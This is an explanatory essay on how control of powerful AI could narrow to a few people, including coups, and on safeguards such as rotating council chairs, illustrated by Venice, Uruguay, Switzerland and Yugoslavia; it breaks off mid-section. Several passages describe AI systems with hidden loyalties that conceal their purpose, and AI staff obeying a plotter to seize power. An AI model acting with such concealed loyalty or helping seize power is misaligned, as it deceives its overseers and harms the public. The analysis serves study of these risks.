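# Distributing Authority over Powerful AI: Rotating Leaders, Councils and Checks on Experts

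## Why control of powerful AI could narrow to a few people

Power concentration means that one person or a small group makes the important decisions and nobody else can stop or remove them. Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) use the term for the risk that a handful of people, most likely heads of government or AI company executives, could gain control of AI systems able to do most of the work of a state or an economy, and use them to make it impossible for others to challenge them. Governments and companies have long used most of the proposed safeguards, such as rotating offices among several people, making decisions in councils, requiring more than one signature for dangerous acts and appointing inspectors to oversee experts. Whether these safeguards would hold against someone with powerful AI depends on how power would become concentrated.

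Rulers have always needed other people's cooperation. A president who orders troops into the capital needs officers to pass on the order and soldiers to carry it out, and a chief executive with something to hide from the board needs staff who keep quiet. Any of them can refuse, stall or leak. The political theorist Hannah Arendt wrote in her essay "On Violence", in a passage reproduced in Amor Mundi's *The Impact of Modern Warfare on Power and Politics* (2013), that even a totalitarian ruler depends on a secret police and its informers. She thought only robot soldiers could remove this limit, by letting one man destroy whomever he pleased at the push of a button.

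Even a military coup depends on the cooperation of many people. Tom Davidson, a researcher at the AI strategy institute Forethought, described how plotters secure it in AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, an August 2025 podcast interview, drawing on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*. Soldiers mostly want to avoid a bloodbath and end up on the winning side, so each one acts on what he expects the others to do. A plotter therefore tries to convince them that the coup is certain to succeed. He may seize the radio station and announce that the generals support him, or gather the senior officers, tell them that everyone has agreed, and wait to see that nobody objects. A tenth of the army can be enough if the rest cannot find out how many of them disagree. Civilians can also withdraw their cooperation. Davidson recalled that a military regime in Ghana gave up power once discontent had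 spread so widely that the rest of society would no longer cooperate.

AI workers could remove the need for all this cooperation. According to *Extreme power concentration*, an overview by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak and Amazon takes 1.5 million to run. Leaders have to persuade a workforce of that size that the undertaking is at least acceptable. An AI system doing the same work behaves as it was trained to, so whoever controls the training decides whether it will refuse.

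### Control points, and two kinds of authority

If human staff no longer supply the check, a great deal turns on who can direct the systems that replace them. A control point is a decision or resource through which someone can command an AI system. Frontier developers, the organisations that train AI models among the most capable in existence, deal with five:

- Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model. Whoever holds them and enough computing power can run the model, including in ways its makers would have blocked.
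- Training determines what a model can do and whose instructions it puts first. A change at this stage travels with every copy.
- Rules of behaviour set out how a model should act. Developers write them down in documents often called model specs and train their models to follow them. A rule that put an executive's orders above the law could do as much damage as a theft of the weights.
- Computing power limits how many copies run, how fast, and on whose projects.
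- Deployment is the choice of who may use which version, and when. Companies use new models internally for months before the public sees them.

Control of an AI system can be divided among organisations. A cloud company may own the machines that run another firm's model, and a defence ministry may write the rules for a system it has bought.

A person or group can have the legal right to make a decision (formal authority) without the practical ability to make it happen or to stop it (actual authority). The essay *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* draws on the sociologist Max Weber to define power in practical terms, as an actor's ability to secure the outcomes it favours, "including over the resistance of others". A board may have the legal right to dismiss a chief executive but be unable to do so if the systems that manage passwords, payments and security respond only to the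 chief executive.

An invented scenario from 80,000 Hours shows how a company could influence a council's decisions without holding most of its seats. The US government places all AI development under an Oversight Council of officials and laboratory executives. A company called Apex AI gets three of the nine seats, so the other members can outvote it. But Apex also supplies the council's security systems, data analysis and AI advisers. When the president proposes to block an Apex merger, the council's economic models forecast collapse and a Chinese lead, and the proposal fails without Apex having to win a vote. The scenario doesn't prove anything about what will happen, but it shows that counting seats can miss the influence a company gains by supplying the systems and advice a council relies on.

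### The argument for AI-enabled coups

The most direct route to concentration is a seizure of power. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, makes the case at length. Their forum post of the same month, also called *AI-enabled coups* (2025), summarises it in three steps: humanity develops superhuman AI, a small group controls it, and it seizes power for that group. They modelled the steps on the familiar argument about AI takeover, in which a misaligned system (one that pursues goals its makers did not intend) seizes power for itself. Solving the alignment problem would answer the takeover argument but not the coup argument, because engineers who can align a system to the good of society can also align it to one person.

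The longer version of the argument has more premises, which are easier to judge separately. AI would have to surpass the best human experts at the work people use to take and keep power, such as weapons development, strategic planning, persuasion and hacking. It would also have to be plentiful. Forethought calculates that by 2030 an AI company could afford to run between one and ten billion copies, each working about five times as many hours as a person. Together they would do the work of 5 to 50 billion people. The calculation assumes that AI systems need as much computation as the human brain to do the same work, so the total could be much too high or much too low.

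Another premise is that institutions would replace people with such systems. Competition between companies, and above all between armies, would push them to do so. A coup would not require full automation, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions while other units stayed out of the way. In the AXRP interview, Davidson applied this to AI, saying that a tenth of a military's AI systems would be enough if they obeyed the plotter and the rest did nothing in a constitutional crisis. A cautious designer might well program systems to do nothing in a crisis because that seems safe, but this would help the plotter.

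The last premise is that the systems would answer to very few people, and Forethought describes three risk factors that could bring this about.

One factor is AI staff openly loyal to a leader. Nobody expects this by default, and the public would press for military and government systems that obey the law. But a head of state is often the formal commander of the armed forces and has a respectable reason to ask that military systems follow his orders. Engineers may train a system to obey both the law and the commander without settling which takes priority when they conflict. Davidson told AXRP that under current law it might be entirely legal to program robot soldiers to follow the commander-in-chief. A war or other emergency would make the leader's request even easier to justify. Of the three factors, this one requires the least, because it involves no deception and only modestly extends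 powers that leaders already have.

Control could also narrow through hidden loyalty, where a system appears to serve the institution that uses it while favouring someone else. Researchers have already built simple demonstrations of models that conceal their purpose until a chosen moment. Forethought judged in 2025 that the deception in such models was basic and easy to discover, and that slipping it into a prominent system would be hard because the work took too many skilled people. The danger grows if AI does that work instead, and if outside auditors have weaker AI than the company they are auditing. Compromised systems might then help to build successors with the same hidden loyalty, until a buyer such as an army acquired one through ordinary procurement.

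The remaining factor, exclusive access, matters even if the army uses no AI. If everyone had the same powerful tools, people could keep one another in check. But access could narrow to fewer AI projects as rising costs leave fewer organisations able to compete. Forethought cites one estimate that the largest training run will cost more than a billion dollars by the start of 2027. Access could also narrow within each project. Security is a good reason to keep ordinary employees away from a model that designs weapons, but the chief executive may claim an exemption, and few employees will need access once AI does the research. A small group could then have capabilities that outsiders do not know about, because the law as of April 2025 did not require companies to disclose what their internal models can do.

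These factors reinforce one another. Research staff who obey only the chief executive would be well placed to plant hidden loyalties in AI systems, and a leader with the best AI could ask it how to get obedient systems into the army.

### Which premises have grown stronger

The premise about automating AI companies has gained the most support since that argument appeared. In September 2026 Anthropic said that AI "leads" more than a quarter of its research and development work (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *Trump's AI stance is politically toxic*). In 2025 Forethought had counted on human researchers, who might notice something odd and object, as a safeguard against hidden loyalties. People still lead most of the work at Anthropic, but the argument predicts that their share will shrink.

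Hacking ability has grown as well. The AI researcher Cotra (2026) writes in *Could a company overpower nations?* that AI systems can now find weaknesses across a huge range of important software, and that developers depend on AI to repair them fast enough. In the same September week, Hashim and colleagues reported that security researchers had used Anthropic's Claude to break into OpenAI and reach many of its algorithmic secrets. This episode supports the claim that AI makes attackers stronger, but it also suggests a leading company may struggle to keep its advances to itself.

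The forecast that the field would shrink has not come true so far. In April 2025 Forethought listed Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as the only companies to have topped one demanding science benchmark. In June 2026 Cotra named the same three and put them within a few months of each other over the previous couple of years. A lead that short would matter more if automated research sped up progress. If progress became ten times faster, a three-month lead would equal thirty months of progress at the present rate. Police and armed forces might then have no defence against the leading company's AI except more of its AI, and the state would rely on that one company. Cotra says this depends on how much progress accelerates, which nobody knows.

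Several other premises remain conjecture: that robots will fully replace soldiers, that AI strategy and persuasion will be good enough to outmanoeuvre a whole political system, and that hidden loyalties will survive a determined audit. The last depends on whether methods of hiding loyalties stay ahead of methods of detecting them, and both are still changing. Forethought expects detection methods to improve and worries mostly about who will have access to them.

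### How likely is it?

*Paths to extreme power concentration*, by the pseudonymous writer nonplus (2026), gives one of the few numerical estimates of this risk. It puts the probability that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future at about 23%. The estimate, from 26 November 2026, assumes that superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) arrives this century and that AI systems reliably do what the people controlling them intend. For someone who thinks there is a 50% chance that both assumptions hold, this scenario contributes about 11 or 12% to the overall probability, to which they would add whatever risk they see in cases where either assumption fails.

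Most of the 23% involves a head of government. The two largest routes are an autocracy that overtakes the democracies in AI and a democratic leader who teams up with a leading AI company. Routes that involve only a company leader come to about 8%, mostly because government officials would notice a company gathering that much power and could act against it. These are the judgments of one author, nonplus, who calls the ranges wide and describes the method as a mixture of gut estimates and a simple model whose inputs are more detailed gut estimates. The essay also appeared in Forethought's newsletter, so it is hardly an independent test of Forethought's argument. The ranking of the routes deserves more weight than the percentages because readers can examine the reasoning behind it.

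For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) ran a Delphi study with 272 experts in late 2025, in which participants gave anonymous ratings over several rounds, read one another's reasons and could revise. For each of 24 risks, experts in the relevant area divided their probability among five levels of harm between 2025 and 2030. On average, they gave power centralisation an 18% chance of causing catastrophic harm if companies and governments carried on as usual (95% confidence interval 12.1 to 24.8%), and 11% if they took practical, cost-effective precautions. When all the experts chose their top three concerns, 23.5% included power centralisation, second only to weapons and cyberattacks.

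The 18% and 23% figures measure different things. The definition that Saeri and colleagues gave their panel includes unfair distribution of benefits and rising inequality, and a loss of more than 100 billion dollars counted as a catastrophe. An expert could expect such a catastrophe and still think rule by 25 people absurd. The seven-point drop is more useful here, because the figure for competition between developers started slightly lower and fell by ten. One participant called power centralisation perhaps "the most stubbornly persistent risk", arguing that the organisations building AI are also the best placed to capture its benefits.

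### Slower routes through wealth and information

Power can also concentrate without anyone seizing it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, states and cultures have served human interests because they could not run without human participation. Voting and consumer choice are the visible controls, but behind them is these systems' dependence on people's labour and thought. As machines become the cheaper alternative, every organisation has a reason to use fewer people, and those that hold out lose to their competitors. This outcome differs from the one Forethought describes, because people in general could lose their influence without any small group gaining it.

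Taxation is the clearest case, because a government that depends on its citizens' taxes has a selfish reason to keep them healthy and employed. Forethought compares a state funded by AI companies to countries rich in oil or minerals, whose governments often become less accountable because their money doesn't come from taxpayers. Elections might continue in such a state. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Rose Hadshar imagined a United States where voters get richer and choose whoever offers the best material benefits, while a few oligarchs decide foreign policy, investment and what people read.

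Uneven economic growth alone could also concentrate wealth, and with it control, among a few people. According to 80,000 Hours, no country now earns more than a quarter of world output, and no company earns as much as 1%. As an illustration, if an economy with a quarter of world output grew by 30% a year while the rest of the world grew by 3%, it would hold 99% after about 25 years. It would have to keep its lead throughout that time despite imitation, trade and hostile neighbours, and 80,000 Hours concedes that many complications make this outcome less likely.

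Control of information would make either kind of wealth harder to oppose. Companies and governments have reasons to keep their AI work secret, and events may move too fast for anyone without the best systems to follow. AI advisers may give answers that favour the firm that built them, either because someone intended the bias or because nobody checked for it. Lobbyists could use AI to tailor a campaign to each legislator. 80,000 Hours calls control of information the least studied part of the subject and doubts that it could produce extreme concentration of power by itself. It matters mainly because it makes other ways of concentrating power harder for voters, boards and courts to notice and stop.

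### Why power may stay spread out

Close competition is the best evidence that control might not narrow to a few people. While three companies stay within months of each other and sell their models to anyone, no single executive has tools that rivals lack. But competition also pushes developers to hurry, which Cotra thinks makes development less safe, so the right number of AI projects is disputed. She would rather require companies to sell any model they use internally, and have a third party verify that they do. That would directly address exclusive access, but it is hard to reconcile with keeping the most dangerous abilities from the public.

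Cheap access to AI may strengthen citizens as well as rulers. The economist Page (2026) argues in *AI and democracy* that AI could spread knowledge at low cost and fairly equally, so that anyone could check a politician's claims against the evidence and the politician's earlier statements. The argument is strongest where officials already have to answer to voters and courts, because fact-checking does citizens little good if they cannot remove a politician who lies.

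Automated research might also speed up progress only slightly, in which case laggards will catch up. 80,000 Hours observes that doubts about alignment would make a would-be dictator hesitate, since an AI that helps to overthrow a government might then turn on its owner. Most powerful people stand to lose if one small group wins, so legislators, generals, rival firms and the press will defend their positions if they can see what is going on. Forethought adds that many who might take power would try only if it were easy, so safeguards may prevent most attempts even if a determined leader could remove them.

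The low figure for company leaders depends on the government's ability to stop a company. A state can inspect, regulate, break up or take over a firm within its borders if it acts before it relies on that firm's AI for defence. It has no such power over its own leader. 80,000 Hours warns that closer government oversight of AI companies could make it harder for executives to seize power but easier for officials, and heads of government already account for most of the risk in nonplus's estimate. The officials who oversee the companies therefore need checks too.

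## How a rotating chair works and what makes the holder step down

Rotation means passing an office among several holders at fixed times under a rule set in advance. On a council that oversees AI, the obvious office to rotate is that of the chair, who runs meetings, sets the agenda and acts for the council between sessions. The chair usually sees urgent reports first and decides which ones the other members discuss. Short terms give each chair less time to use these advantages to gain personal control. But a chair could refuse to leave on schedule, so a rotation also needs something that makes stepping down the better choice.

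### The rules of a rotation

The designers of a rotation must decide who is eligible, who sets the order, how long a turn lasts, what the chair may do, what the chair keeps afterwards and how the others can remove a chair. The Republic of Venice, whose hereditary nobles, the patricians, rotated many offices among themselves, had detailed rules on most of these points. One example is the Council of Ten, which handled conspiracies and state security. *Consiglio dei Dieci* (Da Mosto, 1937) traces the council to 1310, when the patricians' assembly, the Great Council, appointed ten men to deal with the aftermath of a plot. The Council of Ten became permanent in 1455. Each month it had three heads, who took turns by the week.

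Eligibility rules determine whether changing the chair makes any difference. Members of the Ten had to be over 40 and hold no other office, and no two could come from the same family. An AI council would need a similar rule against two members sharing an employer or patron, because someone who had picked all seven members might stay in control no matter who was chair.

The order of turns matters because whoever can change it can skip a rival, or put a friend in the chair for the month when a big decision is due. A published list that only a large majority can change removes most of that discretion. Drawing lots shortly before each turn also prevents anyone from bribing or threatening the next chair in advance.

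A head of Venice's Council of Ten served for one month and then had to wait another month before serving again. The rector of Ragusa (now Dubrovnik), the republic's highest official, also served for one month but could not hold the office again for two years. Such short terms leave a chair little time to build a following, but also little time to learn the job, so permanent staff may end up making the decisions.

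A bad chair does less harm when he can do little alone. The heads of Venice's Council of Ten started the council's business and carried out its decisions, but it took at least two of them to bring a matter before the council. Venice's chief sages, six ministers who prepared business for the Senate, changed their chair every week. The presiding sage put the question and heard the others before giving his own view, which made it harder for him to steer them.

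An AI council would need to pay more attention than Venice did to what a chair keeps after leaving office. A former chair might still have an administrator's password, a copy of the model weights, or staff who owe him their jobs. He might also have given an AI system instructions that stay in force after he leaves. He would then keep much of his actual authority after his formal authority ended. A proper handover cancels the former chair's access and lets the successor inspect and reverse standing instructions.

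It must be possible to remove the chair without the chair's cooperation. Da Mosto records that a head of the Ten lost his post after eight consecutive days of absence, and an ordinary member after three weeks. At least one state attorney had to attend the council. He had no vote, but he could accuse any member who acted illegally and suspend the council's decisions. The doge, the elected head of state, could summon the council on any day, even at night, so the heads could not avoid a meeting by refusing to call one.

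### How rotation differs from term limits

On a council of seven with a yearly rotation, the chair returns to an ordinary seat after a year, and the same seven people remain on the council. A term limit requires a person to leave office after a maximum time. Replacing the whole council removes all seven members on one day, along with everything they have learned about the work.

A constitution can combine a rotating chair with term limits. Venice's six chief sages served for six months and could not return to the office for another six. Three new sages arrived every three months, so half the group always had some experience. The chair rotated among them weekly. The weekly change limited what any one sage could do as chair, and the six-month limit kept the same six from becoming entrenched.

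Term limits have a drawback that rotation among sitting members mostly avoids. According to a primer from the University of Chicago Center for Effective Government, a limit stops voters from re-electing the person they chose last time. An incumbent who cannot run again also loses one reason to work hard and stay honest. Smart and Sturm (2013), in *Term limits and electoral accountability*, found a benefit that can outweigh this. In their theoretical model, politicians who have less to gain from staying in office act more on their real preferences, so voters learn what an incumbent is like and can choose better at the next election.

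A member who steps down as chair keeps a seat and still has to work with the others, so the council retains the former chair's experience and some influence over that person. But it cannot keep an unusually good chair in place.

### Why rivals agree to take turns

The working paper *Committee Election and Rotation* gives a theory of turn-taking in public office. Voters elect two or more people to the same office, each for a full term. They take turns holding the exclusive right to use its powers, each turn being shorter than the term. This keeps tenures short while reducing the effort of constantly finding new people.

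Suppose a city wants nobody to run its treasury for more than a month in a row. If it uses one-month terms and bans immediate re-election, it needs 36 elections in three years and may have to train a newcomer after most of them. It could instead hold one election for three treasurers, who take monthly turns for three years, so that each does the job twelve times. The city would still have 36 handovers, and policy may change abruptly when the treasurers disagree. The European Union had this problem with the presidency of its Council, which moves to another country every six months, and responded by grouping presidencies in threes around a common agenda.

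Turn-taking also keeps responsibility clear. If one person holds the power for a month, everyone knows who made that month's decisions, whereas members of a committee that decides everything jointly can each blame the others for a bad result.

*Committee Election and Rotation* predicts that rotation will appear mostly where the electorate is split into factions, as in Bosnia and Herzegovina with its three-member presidency. A faction that loses an ordinary election gets nothing until the next one, and the winner may use that time to secure the next one too. If the factions take turns in office, those out of office have a reason to wait. Each faction also has a reason to keep the office's powers modest, since its rivals will soon be using them.

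The paper's case study covers three high offices in Venice, where patrician families competed for influence. The chief sages, the heads of the Ten and the officials at the mint all took turns. Officials at the mint were tempted to cheat because people who used silver coins could not easily check how much silver was in them. Stahl, in *The Money Changer and the Mint*, describes the controls on the three masters of the silver mint. A law of 1400 required all three to testify in front of a merchant that his ingots were pure enough. Officials at the Rialto market exchanged written tallies with the mint every day, and an official who discovered a fraud received half the fine.

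It is hard to say how much the turns themselves contributed. Stahl observes that Venice kept passing reforms that demanded the same record-keeping, which suggests that people often neglected it. Venice did have an unusually stable currency, but its rulers had their own reasons to want one, since they lived by trade and would have lost money if the state had repaid their loans in debased coin. The case shows that rivals can share an office in this way for a long time, but it is weaker evidence that sharing the office kept them honest.

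Venice also shows that rotating offices can leave power concentrated in a small group, which matters for AI. The University of Oxford's *The Proud Oxymorons of Venice's Parliamentary Culture* describes a political class that was republican internally, with one equal vote for each patrician, but closed to almost everyone else. Within that class, a smaller circle rotated the leading offices among its members and in effect ruled the state. Similarly, if the heads of five AI companies took turns chairing a council that nobody else could overrule, none of them might dominate, but the five would still hold power over everyone else.

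### Turn-taking in the laboratory

Researchers can test whether taking turns in power helps rivals to cooperate. In *Trust in the Executive*, Weintraub, Durant and colleagues (2018) start from the premise that opposing leaders need to respond quickly in the short term, trust each other in the medium term, and adapt their agreements in the long term. They argue that common institutions force leaders to trade these off, a problem they call a "time horizon trilemma". For example, a leader who has won all the power can act fast, but the loser has little reason to trust him. If both sides must agree, the loser has protection, but either side can block an urgent response or refuse to update an old bargain.

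Weintraub and colleagues' alternative adapts the Roman Republic's system of two consuls, which lasted more than 400 years. Two opposing executives alternate as the final decision-maker, in short turns within a single term. In the laboratory, participants played games under four arrangements: winner-takes-all, required consensus, required turn-taking, and both requirements together. Testing each requirement with and without the other can separate the effect of alternating from the effect of a veto. The researchers concluded that turn-taking was a promising way to deal with the trilemma, and presented the result as an initial estimate.

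The experiment is useful evidence about how rivals behave when they know their turn is coming, but it is much less useful for predicting whether a chair will leave, because the rules required the players to alternate. A real chair may be able to bribe the people who enforce the rules, or lock the next chair out of the building. The experiment also had only two executives, so each returned to power after sitting out one turn, while a member of a council of seven waits for six. Laboratory experiments also cannot offer a prize comparable to permanent control of a state.

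### When stepping down pays

A simple model can fill part of that gap. In it, the chair is a calculating person with no scruples, and the numbers are invented for illustration.

A council has n members, and each seat is worth s per period to the person in it, in money, status or influence. Holding the chair is worth an extra r. Members value a reward one period away at d times the same reward now, where d is less than 1. At the end of a turn, the holder can step down or refuse to leave. A refusal succeeds with probability p, and the holder then gets R in every later period. If it fails, the holder loses everything, including the seat.

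A chair who steps down keeps the seat for good, which is worth s/(1 − d) in total. The chair's office comes round again once the other n − 1 members have served, and then every n periods, which adds r · dⁿ⁻¹/(1 − dⁿ). Refusing is worth pR/(1 − d) on average. Multiplying everything by (1 − d) turns these totals into amounts per period, and stepping down pays if

s + r · dⁿ⁻¹ · (1 − d)/(1 − dⁿ) ≥ pR

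For a council of seven with d = 0.9, s = 1 and r = 0.5, the left side is about 1.05. If a successful refusal is worth five times as much as a seat (R = 5), the chair should refuse whenever the chance of success is above 21%. At R = 50, the threshold falls to 2.1%.

The seat accounts for 1 of that 1.05, and all the future turns in the chair account for only 0.05. The table shows the chance of success above which the holder is better off refusing to step down, under the original rules and under two changes to them.

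| Value of a successful refusal (R) | Original rules | No further turns in the chair | A failed refusal costs only future turns, not the seat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 21% | 20% | 1.3% |
| 50 | 2.1% | 2.0% | 0.1% |

Abolishing all future turns hardly changes the result, but letting a failed usurper keep an ordinary seat changes it enormously, because the chair then risks very little by refusing to leave. A council that wants its chairs to step down should therefore care much more about whether it can defeat and expel a chair who refuses than about how soon each member gets another turn.

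The promise of another turn gives even a patient chair little reason to step down. If the chair values the distant future as much as the present, future turns add at most r/n, or about 0.07 here. With two members instead of seven they add 0.24, so alternation between two rivals, as in the Roman consulate, gives each a somewhat better reason to wait. Making the office more attractive would be a poor solution. To deter someone with a 10% chance of winning a prize of 50, it would have to be worth an extra 39 seats, and an office with that much power would probably also make it easier to refuse to step down.

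The calculation also assumes that later chairs will step down. Suppose each of the other members has a 5% chance of seizing power at the end of a turn and abolishing the other seats. Keeping a seat is then worth about 30% less, and with R = 5 a chair is better off refusing to step down if the chance of success is above about 15%, rather than 21%. Members who distrust their successors therefore have more reason to refuse first. The trust that Weintraub and colleagues studied would help here, although their games did not allow a player to keep the office.

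Unlike the chair in the model, many real chairs would step down because they believe in the rules or care what others think of them, and many would never risk everything for a small chance of ruling. The model also fixes p in advance, but a real chair can spend a whole turn raising it by promoting allies or collecting passwords. Shorter turns help mainly by leaving less time for this, but they don't reduce what a successful usurper would gain.

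### Where the resistance comes from

No higher authority stood over the Venetian patricians to enforce their rules. Smith and Al-Bawwab (2016) argue in *Constraining Elites* that constitutional limits on such an elite must be self-enforcing, meaning its members need their own reasons to obey the limits and to make one another obey. They count Venice's dispersed power, complicated elections, term limits and oaths of office among these self-enforcing limits.

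In 1355 the Venetian doge Marino Faliero, seven months into office, tried to overthrow the republic and make himself prince. The Council of Ten had him beheaded and condemned several of his fellow conspirators. His case shows the model's penalty being carried out, though not against a chair who refused to hand over power, since the office of doge did not rotate.

The Ten themselves were harder to restrain. Da Mosto reports that their monthly heads often tried to exceed their powers but that others always called them back to their duty. The council as a whole, however, moved over time from policing into finance and foreign policy. It met in secret and had a fund for which it accounted to nobody. The state attorneys could challenge its decisions but rarely did. In 1582 the patricians in the Great Council refused to confirm any of the fifteen extra members who sat with the Ten on grave matters,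 and a reform gave the Senate control of public money and supervision of the mint. Changing the heads every month had not stopped the council from expanding its powers, but a larger assembly that controlled appointments could reduce them, at least for a while. By the eighteenth century a small tribunal drawn from the Ten, the State Inquisitors, had absorbed most of the council's powers.

An AI council would need its own ways to resist a chair who refuses to step down, and these would have to be in place before a dispute began. The outgoing chair's access should expire on a set date, and the successor's should start without the outgoing chair's approval. The other members should be able to meet, read the system's records and suspend the chair's account without the chair's consent. Staff, and any AI systems that do staff work, should take orders from whoever lawfully holds the office, so that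 a chair's personal instructions stop applying when the turn ends.

These measures matter more if AI systems can do the work that a usurper like Faliero needed fellow conspirators to do. That would raise the chance of success, and control of those systems could also make success worth more. In the model, when success is worth fifty times as much as a seat, raising the chance of it from 2% to 3% is enough to make refusing to step down the better choice.

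## What rotation has done in governments and companies

Several countries have been headed by a collegial executive, a group of members of equal rank who decide together, with a rotating chair. Huawei, the Chinese maker of telecommunications networks and AI chips, has rotated jobs among its senior managers since 2004. The people who took turns in these cases held real power, which they could keep or give up.

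### Do shared executives protect democracy?

Historians have tended to call collegial executives indecisive and to blame them for democratic decline. Altman (2020) describes *Checking Executive Personalism* as the first empirical test of that charge. It covers only Uruguay, because no other robust democracy has switched twice between one leader and a collegial executive. Uruguay had councils from 1919 to 1933 and from 1952 to 1967.

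Altman used the synthetic control method to estimate how democratic Uruguay would have been without its councils. The method combines data from other countries, weighted so that the combination resembles Uruguay before the councils were introduced, and then compares its level of democracy with Uruguay's afterwards. Altman found that the councils had no impact on Uruguay's level of democracy.

This answers the critics, but it provides little evidence that councils protect democracy. A country's general level of democracy is a poor measure of protection against a coup, because coups are rare and a safeguard against them has no visible effect in years when nobody attempts one. Two councils in one country also give few chances to see whether the safeguard works.

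It is also hard to tell whether councils restrain politicians or whether politicians who already restrain one another set up councils. Comparing Uruguay with a mixture that had a similar record removes part of this problem, but Uruguayans had their own reasons for changing the constitution when they did. The reference article *Uruguay, Colegiado* traces the 1952 council to a rivalry inside the Colorado Party. César and Lorenzo Batlle, sons of the politician who had first proposed a council, were losing ground to their cousin Luis Batlle Berres, whose faction won the 1950 election overwhelmingly. Luis Alberto de Herrera, leader of the rival Blanco Party, had long opposed a council but joined the call for one after that defeat. Batlle Berres could not prevent a referendum and ended up supporting the reform, so his rivals were strong enough to restrain him before the council existed.

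Broader comparisons have the same weakness. Adrian Vatter and Julian Bernauer studied 61 democracies between 1990 and 2015. According to the University of Bern's *Shared power, more satisfied people*, they linked shared power to greater satisfaction and concentrated power to higher election turnout. The link with satisfaction may exist because contented countries find it easier to share power.

### The historical case for collective leadership

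The political scientist Archie Brown (2016), in *Against the Führerprinzip*, argues from history that groups at the top do less harm than single leaders. The title refers to the Nazi doctrine that everyone owes obedience to the leader. Brown compares periods of collective and personal rule in the two largest communist states. The Soviet Union was highly authoritarian both in the 1920s and after Stalin's death in 1953, but much less murderous than under his personal rule. In 1937 and 1938 alone, the authorities arrested almost 1.6 million people and shot about 682,000 of them. In China, Mao's Great Leap Forward killed at least thirty million people, mostly through starvation, and the periods before and after his personal rule were far less lethal. Brown claims only that collective rule is the lesser evil among dictatorships.

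One reason he gives is that a dominant leader stops hearing bad news. By June 1941 Stalin had decided that Germany would not attack that year. The day before it did, his security chief ordered four officers sent to labour camps for repeatedly reporting that an invasion was coming.

Brown sees a milder version of this in democracies. Geoffrey Howe, the minister whose resignation speech triggered Margaret Thatcher's fall in 1990, recalled that discussions among ministers and officials always turned to how she would react, even when she was absent. Clement Attlee, by contrast, coordinated a team of strong ministers and let them run their departments, and Brown thinks his government changed Britain as deeply as Thatcher's did. An essay by Anthony King, printed after Brown's, describes how President Kennedy got franker advice during the Cuban missile crisis by encouraging his advisers to talk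 without him present.

Comparing a country with itself at different times removes many differences of culture and geography, but the leaders' own experiences could also explain the change. Stalin's successors had lived in fear of him, and many of Mao's had suffered in the Cultural Revolution, so both groups had reasons to avoid another such leader whatever the rules were. The rules gave limited protection. The Politburo, the Soviet party's top committee, existed throughout Stalin's dictatorship, and the more collective habits of China's leaders after Mao did not prevent the removal of presidential term limits in 2018. A reviewer in Prospect called Brown's general argument respectable but saw a "personal assault" on one politician behind it. Starting from the worst dictators and the best teams also makes the pattern look stronger than it would if every government were counted.

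### Four countries with a rotating chair

The Swiss, Uruguayan, Yugoslav and Bosnian executives all rotated the chair, but they differed in what else held it in check.

| Executive | Length of turn | What the chair could do | Who could resist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switzerland: Federal Council, seven members, since 1848 | One year | Run meetings, break ties, take urgent decisions that the council must approve afterwards | Six colleagues, the parliament that elects them, voters in referendums |
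| Uruguay: National Council, nine members, 1952–67 | One year, after a first chair who served three | Preside over the council and act as head of state | Eight colleagues, three of them from the opposition |
| Yugoslavia: Presidency, eight members in 1991 | One year | Call and run meetings, speak for the presidency | Seven colleagues, the republics' governments and, in practice, the army |
| Bosnia and Herzegovina: Presidency, three members, under the 1995 constitution | Eight months | Run meetings, speak for the presidency | Two colleagues, legislators with a veto, an international official |

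The two chambers of the Swiss parliament, sitting together, elect the seven federal councillors for four years. Each year the chambers also choose one of the seven as president, by custom in order of seniority. The president continues to run a ministry, as the others do. A president who steps down loses so little that, in the stepping-down model, the chair's extra value is close to zero.

The Swiss council has also limited the power of a politician with a large personal following. Christoph Blocher, a billionaire who had helped make the Swiss People's Party the country's largest, joined the council after the 2003 election. He had one vote in seven, and parliament replaced him in 2007. His party went into opposition but had no way to bring down the government.

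Switzerland's yearly change of president hasn't brought new people into power. The Radicals, together with the Liberals, had been in government for 172 years by Swissinfo's count, longer than any party in any other democracy. The council also has trouble acting as one body. Sustainable Governance Indicators' *Executive Capacity* ranks Switzerland ninth among governments on this measure, but reports that agreement has become harder as the parties have polarised, so individual ministries take more of the initiative. Members of an AI council could likewise each run one company's systems with little regard for the others, and a rotating chair would not stop them.

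Uruguay thought of itself as the Switzerland of Latin America and adopted a Swiss-style executive council, but *Collegiate Executives and Direct Democracy in Switzerland and Uruguay* concludes that the results were quite different because the contexts differed. The council had little support from the start. According to Country Studies' *The Constitution*, fewer than half of the 1.1 million voters took part in the 1951 referendum, and the reform passed by a small margin. The largest party received six seats and the runner-up three. The presidency rotated only among the largest party's six members, so the opposition could observe and object as council members but could not preside. Country Studies adds that the two parties also divided the seats on the boards of state bodies three to two.

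Yearly turns began only after Andrés Martínez Trueba, already the elected president, had headed the council from 1952 to 1955, according to the chronology in the University of Central Arkansas' *Uruguay (1911-present)*. Luis Batlle Berres, whose rivals had pushed for the council, succeeded him. He still reached office, but as one of nine members, and he gave up the chair a year later. In 1959 the Blancos took over the majority after winning their first national election in more than ninety years.

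Discontent with the state of the country ended the council. Country Studies' *Economic Crisis and Decline* reports that parts of both parties blamed the collegial system for Uruguay's difficulties. In November 1966 voters approved a constitution that restored a single president, with greater powers and a five-year term. It is less clear that the council had caused the difficulties. Presidents carried out the coups of 1933, 1942 and 1973. Gabriel Terra, who controlled the police while the first council ran much of the civilian government, closed the council and the legislature in 1933. Alfredo Baldomir dissolved parliament in 1942, when Uruguay had no council, and Juan María Bordaberry did so with the army's support in 1973, six years after the second council ended. The dates don't prove that a council would have prevented any of the three coups, but they weaken the claim that sharing the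 executive was what endangered Uruguay's democracy.

### How Yugoslavia's handover failed

Yugoslavia's leader, Josip Broz Tito, left a system meant to stop any one republic from dominating the others. Each of the six republics and Serbia's two autonomous provinces, Kosovo and Vojvodina, had a seat on the presidency, which collectively commanded the armed forces. After Tito died in May 1980, the chair passed to a different member every May in a fixed order, and eleven handovers took place on schedule.

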